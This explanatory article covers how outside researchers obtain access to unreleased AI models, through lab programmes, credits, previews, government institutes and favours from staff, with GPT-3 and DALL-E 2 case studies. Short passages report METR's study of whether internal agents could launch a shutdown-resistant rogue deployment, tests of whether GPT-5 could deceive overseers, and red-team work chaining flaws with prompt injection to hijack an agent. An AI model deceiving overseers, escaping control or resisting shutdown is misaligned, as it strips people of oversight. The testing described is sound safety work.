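# How outside researchers get access to unreleased AI models: formal programmes, favours from staff, and trust

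## What an unreleased model is, and why outsiders ask to test it

A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, make large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A lab trains a model, tests it, often lets its own staff use it for a while, and then releases it to the public. An unreleased model is a model, or a version of one, that the lab can run but the public cannot yet use. An outside tester is any person or organisation that examines such a model without working for the lab. Outside testers need someone's permission. Either the company grants access on stated terms (formal access), or someone who can already use the model helps them without a programme or contract (an informal favour).

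### What exists before release

A model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts little by little. Labs save copies during training, called checkpoints. Checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, and the one a tester sees may not be the one customers get. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers several versions of the model. Anthropic ran most of its tests on the final checkpoint, but some of the troubling behaviour it reports came from earlier ones, and for certain risks it used a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Anyone reporting test results for Mythos therefore needs to specify which version they tested.

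Normally only employees can run a checkpoint while training continues, but that may be changing. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before launch. It named no partner and set no access terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

When a version works well enough, staff start using it for real work. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. The model that employees use can differ a good deal from the later product. It may refuse less, and it may have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. Some of these models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed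 a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release. The company told reporters that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

A limited preview opens a model to a few chosen outsiders. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. At the end of September, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A model in preview is partly released, but researchers outside the chosen group still can't use it. An earlier model held back for fear of harm was GPT-2, a text generator. In 2019, OpenAI at first released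 only a weaker version because it worried about misinformation. In hindsight that worry was overblown, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

Outsiders know some models only from a paper. One example is Imagen, Google's 2022 image generator, which a later section discusses. Readers of such a paper see the outputs its authors selected but cannot try their own prompts.

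### Why the lab decides

Most leading models are closed, which means the company keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through an interface the company runs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) contrasts closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. The company behind a closed model chooses who gets an account, which checkpoint they use, how many requests they can make and when the account stops working.

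The lab also chooses how much of the model a tester can access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from grey-box access, which reveals some internal quantities, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and white-box access, which opens the whole system and lets the tester retrain it. Labs sometimes add to black-box access the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which ordinary users often cannot see. It can show testers whether a poor answer came from a refusal or a real lack of ability.

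Rules on outside access exist, but they are loose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is rarely available more than a few weeks before launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

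### Three reasons for asking

One reason outsiders ask to test an unreleased model is to check a claim that nobody else can reproduce. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on debates inside the two companies. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that has been open since 1859, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Mathematicians can check a written proof without the model, but they can't check how much of the work the model did, how many attempts failed first, or whether it could do the same thing again. To find out, somebody has to run the model, preferably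 somebody with no stake in the answer. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting access to the same version lets others repeat an experiment and makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

Other testers want to inform a lab's decision before it is made. A tester who waits for the public version is too late to affect the launch and may also learn less, because the filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues worry most about false negatives, where nobody finds a dangerous ability that the model has, although better access would also make testers less likely to overstate a danger. Hurel and colleagues argue for outside testing because developers work fast and under commercial pressure, and may miss things despite good intentions. Before the Mythos preview, Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government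 organisations, to look at risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It reports that it included their results in its overall risk assessment. It is harder to tell how much those results influenced the decision to hold the model back, which Anthropic attributes to abilities it found in its own testing.

Outsiders also ask to test unreleased models because a lab may already rely on one internally, where it could do harm whether or not it is ever launched. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how staff used and monitored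 them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down.

Kwon and Casper observe that a model in internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or competitor tests that a product on the market does. Outsiders often do not know that there is a model to ask about. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for a month when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported the accidental data leak that made the model public knowledge on 26 March 2026.

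### The gap between internal use and release

The dates for Mythos are unusually precise. After a 24-hour internal safety review, Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026, then published the system card and announced the partner preview on 7 April. Staff therefore had access six weeks before the preview, and there was no date for a general release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. These two figures can't establish a trend, because one covers staff use and the other covers preparation, and labs seldom publish either.

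Opinion about the future leans towards longer gaps before release, or no release at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the participants are close to the work. One gave distillation as a reason for keeping models internal, meaning that rivals can train cheaper models on the outputs of a better one. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, had already argued that a growing number of the most advanced systems might only ever be used inside the company, because the first lab to automate its own research gains a self-reinforcing lead. Several of those interviewed also raised a reason to release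 models, which is that labs need to earn money from customers.

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay of mid-2026, argues that the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access will matter more over time even if it stays the same length. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model at time T speeds up research. If outsiders have the best model from a period δ earlier, the insiders' advantage is U(T) divided by U(T − δ). If U grows exponentially, as e^(kT), the advantage is e^(kδ), so a three-month delay gives insiders the same advantage in any year. If progress is faster than exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising, the advantage grows with T even though δ stays the same.

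The essay quantifies this using numbers from a model by AI Futures, a forecasting group. The speed-ups in the table come from the essay, and dividing them gives the insiders' advantage.

| Forecast date | Speed-up with the newest model | With a model 3 months older | Insiders' advantage | With a model 6 months older | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | 1.4 | about 1.5× | 1.9 |
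| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 9 | 3.3× | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 20 | 9× | 189 |

These figures come from a speculative forecast, and the essay puts question marks beside the outsiders' figures for 2028. It also says the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders tend to work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on its premise that progress will be faster than exponential. One commenter doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing without selling better models. The reply was that they might do so for some time as more customers adopt existing models.

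The essay is mostly about outsiders who want to use strong models for their own research. Another commenter distinguished this from studying the models themselves, which requires different tools, such as the ability to retrain a model or look at its internals. The gap between public and unreleased models matters for studying them too, because even a careful test of a public model may describe a system well behind the lab's latest. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, drawing on Mills's reporting, describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. That claim rests on unnamed sources, and outsiders without access cannot measure the gap.

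### Why labs refuse

Theft is the most obvious fear. Hurel and colleagues, whose work had Google's support, list stolen weights, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test has ended, which state-sponsored attackers, among others, might exploit. Trade secrets can also leak without theft. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one who works for several labs may accidentally carry know-how between them. Testers could also misuse the model themselves, since a version without safeguards is as useful for planning a cyberattack as for measuring the risk of one.

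Staff time may well decide many requests. Someone at the lab has to set up the access, monitor it and answer questions, often while also preparing a launch. A commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that once one organisation has special access, others start asking for it too.

Charnock and colleagues think that labs can deal with most of this by borrowing measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a tester does, confidentiality agreements, and a single staff member who handles the contact. The risk of bad publicity is harder to remove, because a tester's job is to find alarming things about the model, and the lab may fear that the tester will reveal them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has refused access for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

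Refusing outsiders access to a model also carries risks. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that careless access can spread dangerous capabilities irreversibly, and that excessive caution can delay safety research until the models are more dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in November 2026, according to Daily Sabah, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

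### Four ways in

The most formal way to get access is through a programme the lab runs or a contract with the lab. METR and Apollo Research have tested models this way, and a few testers work inside the lab for a period as embedded assessors.

Government institutes have their own agreements with labs, and a researcher can take part in the testing by working for or with an institute. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release.

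Labs also give early access to selected people, including writers and trial users. Before the April preview, Anthropic let an even smaller group try Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that group's feedback was clear.

The last route is a favour from someone with access, who runs a few prompts for an outsider or recommends them for an account. Commenters on the 2026 essay recalled that around 2023 an outsider could get the base version of GPT-4, the model before its training as an assistant, by sending a Slack message. They thought non-public models had since become much harder to access.

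## Applying through a formal programme

Programmes that accept applications from any researcher mostly cover released models. Labs generally choose the testers themselves for tests before release. A researcher without an institution or a track record is therefore unlikely to get access to an unreleased model by applying, although some programmes offer other useful things, such as free use of public models.

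### Outside testing run by the labs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outsiders into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team runs its own tests on an early checkpoint. For GPT-5, teams tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive the people overseeing it, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. METR measured the length of tasks the model could complete, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested its knowledge of virology. A team that wants this work benefits from having its tests ready, because there is little time to build them in the weeks before a launch.

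Methodology reviewers check the lab's own experiments. OpenAI used them for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, so OpenAI first retrained gpt-oss itself to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its results and explaining its methods. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. A review like this suits researchers who have the expertise but not the equipment, though they must rely on the information the lab gives them.

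In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own field and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version without safeguards. The experts made up their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. Knowing biology mattered more than knowing AI, so this may be the kind of testing that a scientist from outside AI is most likely to be invited to do.

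OpenAI describes all three as work by people it has invited, and gives no way to apply. It offers to pay every assessor, so money isn't the obstacle. Testers must sign a confidentiality agreement, which a later section covers.

OpenAI has recruited more openly in the past. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, describes how the company let 50 outside researchers test GPT-4 before release. It picked them for their research or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. In 2023 OpenAI publicly invited applications to a standing Red Teaming Network (red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws) and said it wanted people from a wider range of countries and fields. Harrington and Vermeulen found no public information about whom it accepted.

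Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). Harrington and Vermeulen name some earlier partners, such as Gryphon Scientific for biosecurity and Thorn for child safety, but could not establish how Anthropic chose them. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 after Claude models reached real systems during safety testing. When it resumed them, it added live monitoring and stricter requirements for outside organisations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Small teams may find those requirements hard to meet.

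Google's known testers are also specialist organisations. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI research arm, names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that tested Gemini 3. Meta long had less need of a programme because anyone could download the weights of its Llama 2 model, and Harrington and Vermeulen left Meta out of their comparison for that reason. Published weights don't give researchers access to models Meta has not released, so METR could examine the company's internal models in early 2026 only because Meta agreed.

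An individual's best chance of joining such a test is probably to work with an organisation that already does them, though the lab may still have to approve them. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research team under the agreements it announced with four evaluation groups in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

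### Credits and fellowships

The programmes with a public application form mostly give out credits. These pay for use of a model through its API, the interface that lets a researcher's own software send prompts to the model. The table lists the terms from Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at a university or other research organisation, and nonprofits that do research | Researchers in AI safety and alignment; no stated need for an affiliation |
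| Award | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | $1,000, occasionally more |
| Decisions | Every three months | First Monday of each month |
| Models | Public models only | Standard public models only |
| Country | Must be one where OpenAI offers its API | Must be one where Claude is available |

An unaffiliated researcher can apply to Anthropic but does not qualify at OpenAI, even though OpenAI says it especially wants to help people with little money or institutional support. The odds at Anthropic may also be poor, since it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't reply to applicants it rejects. Anyone in a supported country can pay for API use without applying.

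Anthropic also sells access to some retired models on request, under a separate arrangement. This could help researchers repeat an old experiment or measure how much a newer model differs from an older one.

In July 2026, OpenAI started a much larger scheme to give 100,000 academics free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 people at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). The scheme lets scientists use a finished product in their work, but does little for someone who wants to examine a model before launch.

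Anthropic's fellowship is harder to get than credits but may lead to more access. At its launch in 2024, it offered 10 to 15 people funding and a mentor at the company for six months of full-time safety research, regardless of previous experience. Fellows get to know staff, and on some matters Anthropic helps outsiders only if they already work with an employee. Credits can also help indirectly, because newcomers can use them to do good research on public models, and OpenAI chose its GPT-4 testers partly for their earlier research.

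### Restricted previews

Labs usually open a preview so that selected users can do a particular job with the model. The arrangement may not include testing it.

Google relied on previews several times in 2026. In July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs software flaws, for governments and "trusted partners" only. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google published no price or selection criteria. Outsiders therefore can't tell what would qualify them as trusted. The same month, Google widened access to its models for trusted researchers and biosecurity groups. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google classes these as low-risk restricted releases.

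Outside researchers can occasionally apply for early access through a form. *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers, engineers and companies could apply for early API access to an upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini for scientific problems. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could already use the upgrade in the Gemini app, so successful applicants got an earlier way to run automated tests rather than access to a model no outsider had seen.

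Governments can also decide who stays in a preview. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop distributing certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence. Anthropic withdrew one model, Fable 5, and halted the rollout of another, Mythos 5. Some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed programme for cybersecurity research, could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. GovConWire reports that the restrictions were temporary but affected foreign nationals among business customers and even some company employees. A researcher outside the United States who plans a long study around a preview should allow for the risk of losing access.

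### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with the labs. They have access to unreleased models and to parts of the safety system that no customer sees. Individual researchers cannot request a model from either body. To get access, they have to join the staff of one of them or a private testing organisation that UK AISI works with.

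OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand its design. After release, the team attacked the product and found two security flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

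UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of those safeguards and switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. Each time the testers got past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the testers tried again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

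These details come from the company being tested. The AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed the collaboration but referred readers to the companies' posts for specifics.

The agreements leave the final decision with the labs. In 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta promised access to UK AISI. By the following spring OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without letting it test them first, according to press reports that Harrington and Vermeulen cite. Labs reportedly worried that other countries would demand the same access, and complained that the institute had not explained how its tests would work or how long they would take.

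Relations improved later in 2024. Google and Anthropic let UK AISI run some tests before full release, and NIST announced agreements between its own institute (CAISI's predecessor) and both Anthropic and OpenAI. Relations may since have worsened. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays reports from September 2026 that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. For Anthropic, this was the second such refusal in a month. OpenAI has stated a preference for the American body, arguing in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI.

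### What has changed since 2024

Outside testing before release was much rarer two years earlier. A survey of the labs' public statements, posted on an online forum in spring 2024, found almost none. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their launches in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The only recent case it found was a small UK AISI test of a Google model. The survey counted only systematic tests for dangerous abilities, using sets of tasks that specialists might have spent thousands of hours building. It left out red teaming, where an expert might try to provoke bad behaviour for about ten hours. Public statements are also an incomplete guide to what labs do, and the survey at first missed that Google had let paid outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks.

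Harrington and Vermeulen looked more broadly, using interviews and public documents to compare OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection on matters such as access before release, cost, account bans and legal protection. Their main conclusion was that developers act as gatekeepers. Each company decides who gets access and for what purpose, so it can favour research that matches its own priorities or threatens its business less. For example, they found that Anthropic donated credits to a US government research scheme for climate projects but excluded any study of Claude itself.

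The study shows that labs can turn away awkward research, but its evidence that they do so is weaker. Rejected applicants get no explanation, so it is hard to tell whether a rejection was due to bias or overworked staff. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that researchers had a "strong impression that access to OpenAI employees improves access to their programs". Nobody had measured this effect, but when a company doesn't publish how it selects people, applicants have good reason to look for a contact inside.

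Harrington and Vermeulen wanted an independent body to vet researchers and allocate access, including to unreleased models. Liang and colleagues at Stanford University suggested one version, a review board that would recommend proposals to the labs, which could still refuse them.

By late 2026 outside testing had grown a great deal. OpenAI arranged a broad set of outside assessments for GPT-5, METR examined internal models at four companies, and Constantin reported that OpenAI had promised to admit testers during training. Control over selection has changed much less, since the labs still decide who takes part in their own programmes. The growth has mostly benefited specialist organisations and governments.

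### Testing after release, and the safe harbour proposal

For most independent researchers, the realistic fallback is to prepare a test and run it as soon as the model becomes public. They need nobody's approval to start, and others can check the result on the same product. But the result comes too late to affect the launch, and companies can change a product's filters without notice. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did too little to identify the exact version in use, so a tester should record the model name, the date and the settings.

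The greater worry is losing the account. The company's monitoring system cannot distinguish a safety researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions from someone who wants the instructions. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and protect them from account bans. Researchers could register their plans in advance so that staff could check a flagged account against its plan, and anyone suspended by mistake could appeal to an independent reviewer. Alternatively, a company could let outside organisations authorise researchers they trust, with those organisations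 taking responsibility for any misuse.

The legal risk to researchers is uncertain. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows prosecution and private lawsuits. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, ruling that people with legitimate access to a database do not break the law by using the database for an improper purpose. A year later, the Department of Justice said it would not prosecute good-faith security research. Harrington and Vermeulen think that someone who only sends prompts from an ordinary account arguably breaks the company's terms but not the anti-hacking law. However, no court had settled the question, and copyright law creates a separate risk for anyone who bypasses a technical protection. Fear of a lawsuit can stop research even if the company would probably lose.

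Labs have adopted parts of the proposal. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic offered some legal protection for good-faith research into security flaws, such as ways to break into their systems. It was unclear whether the protection covered safety research, such as getting a model to explain how to make a weapon. OpenAI lets researchers appeal against a suspension but still holds them to its usage policy.

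Anthropic doesn't exempt researchers in its credit programme from its *Usage Policy* either, but it pays for reports of ways round its models' safeguards. In 2026 it announced a scheme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit such findings. The policy also mentions programmes in which people doing certain cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply for adjusted safeguards. Only close collaborators of an Anthropic employee can get an exemption from the policy itself, and the employee has to start the internal approval process for them.

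These measures fall short of a general promise not to ban or sue good-faith testers. The companies have some reason for caution, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher, but they have managed this risk in a controlled setting. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied models for a public red-teaming event, where 2,244 participants worked on secure laptops and could enter forbidden prompts without risking a ban.

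### Whether the law gives a right to access

No law in force appears to give an independent researcher a right to use an unreleased model. When Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed the rules in August 2024, the British and American measures on outside access were voluntary, while the European Union's AI Act was binding on companies. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and assess their risks, and it puts the EU's AI Office in charge of enforcement. The office's power to supervise companies does not entitle university researchers to access their models.

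Later commitments also favour chosen assessors. The EU's loosely worded code of practice does not entitle any particular researcher to be an evaluator. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. It then signed contracts with four groups.

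The closest thing researchers have to a right of access is Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. It lets researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society, and a platform can refuse only on limited grounds, such as a serious threat to security or confidential information. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. The article covers data about services already in use, so it would not help anyone test a model before launch. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest it as a pattern for a future law on AI models, with an independent body to judge applications.

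## Asking a member of staff for a favour

A researcher who can't get access through a programme may still know, or be able to reach, somebody who already uses the model. The usual favour is to run a few prompts for the researcher, without giving them an account.

### How a favour works

The outsider starts by finding someone with access. The easiest employees to identify are those named on a lab's technical papers, and some of them discuss their work on social media. Gary Marcus reports in *Horse rides astronaut* that in 2022 a laboratory at Berkeley obtained an output from Google's Imagen by asking a member of the team on Twitter (see the next section). Early users outside the company can be easier to approach, because some of them volunteer. Swimmer963 (2022), in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, spent probably dozens of hours exploring OpenAI's new image generator and invited readers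 to post requests in the comments.

Next, the outsider sends the employee the test, with the exact wording of each prompt and the number of outputs wanted. The employee has to decide whether to ask a manager first. The employee then runs the prompts and returns the results.

An outside researcher who asks a member of staff to run prompts sees only what that person sends back. If the staff member improves the wording of a prompt, or runs it five times and forwards the most interesting answer, the result changes without the researcher knowing. The researcher should therefore ask for every output, unedited, and for the model version if the staff member is free to share it.

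### Approved, unapproved and from an existing user

Favours differ mainly in who has agreed to them, which affects what the staff member risks by helping. Labs publish little about how they treat staff who run prompts for outsiders, so the risks described here are mostly inferred from how employment and user agreements normally work.

With an approved favour, the employee gets the employer's permission before running the outsider's prompts. The employee risks little beyond some lost time and an awkward conversation if the model does badly. The outsider can name the helper and describe the set-up openly. But the company learns about the test in advance and can refuse it or ask to see the results first.

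An unapproved favour puts nearly all of the risk on the employee. Companies normally require staff to keep unreleased work confidential, and a single output can reveal that a model exists or what it can do. If the company logs internal use, it can trace the prompts to the employee, who could lose access or be dismissed (a later section covers dismissals at OpenAI). The result is also less useful to readers, who have to take it on trust because the outsider cannot name the employee, or perhaps even the model, without exposing their source.

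An existing user who helps a researcher doesn't risk a job but could lose their account. What they can share depends on the terms of use. Swimmer963 could share most DALL-E 2 images but not photorealistic faces, which the terms barred users from posting publicly. Some early users sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may reveal, and could break it by sending outputs to a stranger. If the terms allow sharing, running someone else's prompt is an ordinary use of the account.

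### Favours and formal access compared

| | Formal access | A favour |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The lab as an organisation | One employee, with or without the employer's consent, or an existing user |
| Written terms | A contract or programme rules | Usually none with the outsider, though the helper's own contract or terms of use still apply |
| Who operates the model | Usually the tester | The helper |
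| Repeatability | The tester can rerun a test until access ends | Only if the helper agrees to do it again and still has the same version |
| Who else can get it | Testers the lab selects | Anyone who can reach a willing helper |
| Freedom to publish | The contract sets it, and the lab may review the report | The outsider has signed nothing, but publishing may get the helper into trouble |

Direct control of the model probably makes the most difference to the quality of the work. A tester who gets a strange answer wants to change one word and try again immediately, and even a short period of formal access allows that. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September. Six days with o1-preview is not much, but METR's staff could spend them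 following up whatever they found. Someone relying on a favour has to ask the member of staff to run each new attempt, and that person will eventually lose patience.

### The GPT-3 tests of 2020

An early and unusually well-documented favour involved GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI announced in May 2020. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test its common sense. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Marcus and Davis (2020) complained that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests indefinitely while giving the media wide access. Douglas Summers-Stay, whom they describe as a colleague with access, ran the experiments for them.

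Nothing in Marcus and Davis's account suggests that Summers-Stay worked for OpenAI, so he seems to have been an existing user who helped them. They thanked him by name, which suggests that none of them saw anything to hide. They don't mention whether anyone asked OpenAI.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, a separate document by Marcus and Davis, gives the full results of 157 tests. These used about 83 prompts, including near-duplicates, because Summers-Stay ran nine prompts only at a temperature of 0 and the rest at both 0 and a second setting. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0, GPT-3 always returned the continuation with the highest probability under the model, so anyone with the same version could in principle reproduce the answer. The second setting, which Summers-Stay preferred for his own work, had a temperature of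 0.7, restricted the choice to the more likely words and discouraged repetition. Running a prompt again at that setting could produce a different answer.

The two men judged 71 of the continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

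These totals don't measure how often GPT-3 fails. Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled sensibly, which saved Summers-Stay a lot of typing, but they kept no record of how many easy successes this removed. The game was also a poor stand-in for GPT-3, which did well on nearly half of the remaining tests. Marcus and Davis called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

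The full list also gives a fairer picture than the magazine article, which prints six failures. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution is to saw the door in half. At Summers-Stay's preferred setting, the same prompt produced advice to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and the output changes subject to a cremation association. GPT-3's response to that prompt at temperature 0 was also acceptable. The article omits both better answers. They fit its claim that GPT-3 was unreliable, but weaken its broader claim that the model had no real understanding of such situations. Readers can check this only because Marcus and Davis published every test, including those that didn't support their argument.

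Marcus and Davis said relying on a favour had forced them to use a small sample and left them less time than they wanted. Most readers could not run the prompts themselves, because OpenAI did not release GPT-3 to the public until November 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*.

In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander tried the six published prompts in 2022 on a more advanced version of the model and scored it 4.5 out of 6. This is evidence that the model had improved, but it doesn't show whether the original tests were fair. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, also revisited some of the prompts and raised the suspicion that OpenAI had fixed particular answers after critics published them. Alexander had checked for this with an older set of Marcus's prompts by adding a similar question to each,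 and found no sign of it. Publishing prompts lets others verify a test, but it makes later success on the same wording weaker evidence.

### The DALL-E 2 tests of 2022

The same two critics examined DALL-E 2 with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson within weeks of its announcement in April 2022. OpenAI had given one of the three an account, though *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) does not specify which. They thank OpenAI for permission to use the images and Aditya Ramesh, one of the researchers behind the system, for clarifying some points. This was much more access and help from OpenAI than the critics had for their GPT-3 tests.

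Marcus and colleagues wrote 14 captions aimed at suspected weaknesses and generated ten images for each at the default settings. Five captions produced at least one image that met the whole description, but no caption produced ten images that all did. They point out that the right measure depends on the use. A graphic artist choosing among ten images needs only one good one, but a safety-critical system has to be right every time.

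OpenAI's rules affected what the researchers could test and show. The content filter rejected a caption about a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus, apparently because it contained the word "war", so they had to rephrase it. For another caption, about a couple in evening wear caught in the rain without umbrellas, DALL-E 2 produced photographic images. OpenAI did not allow users to publish photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so the researchers asked for an oil painting instead.

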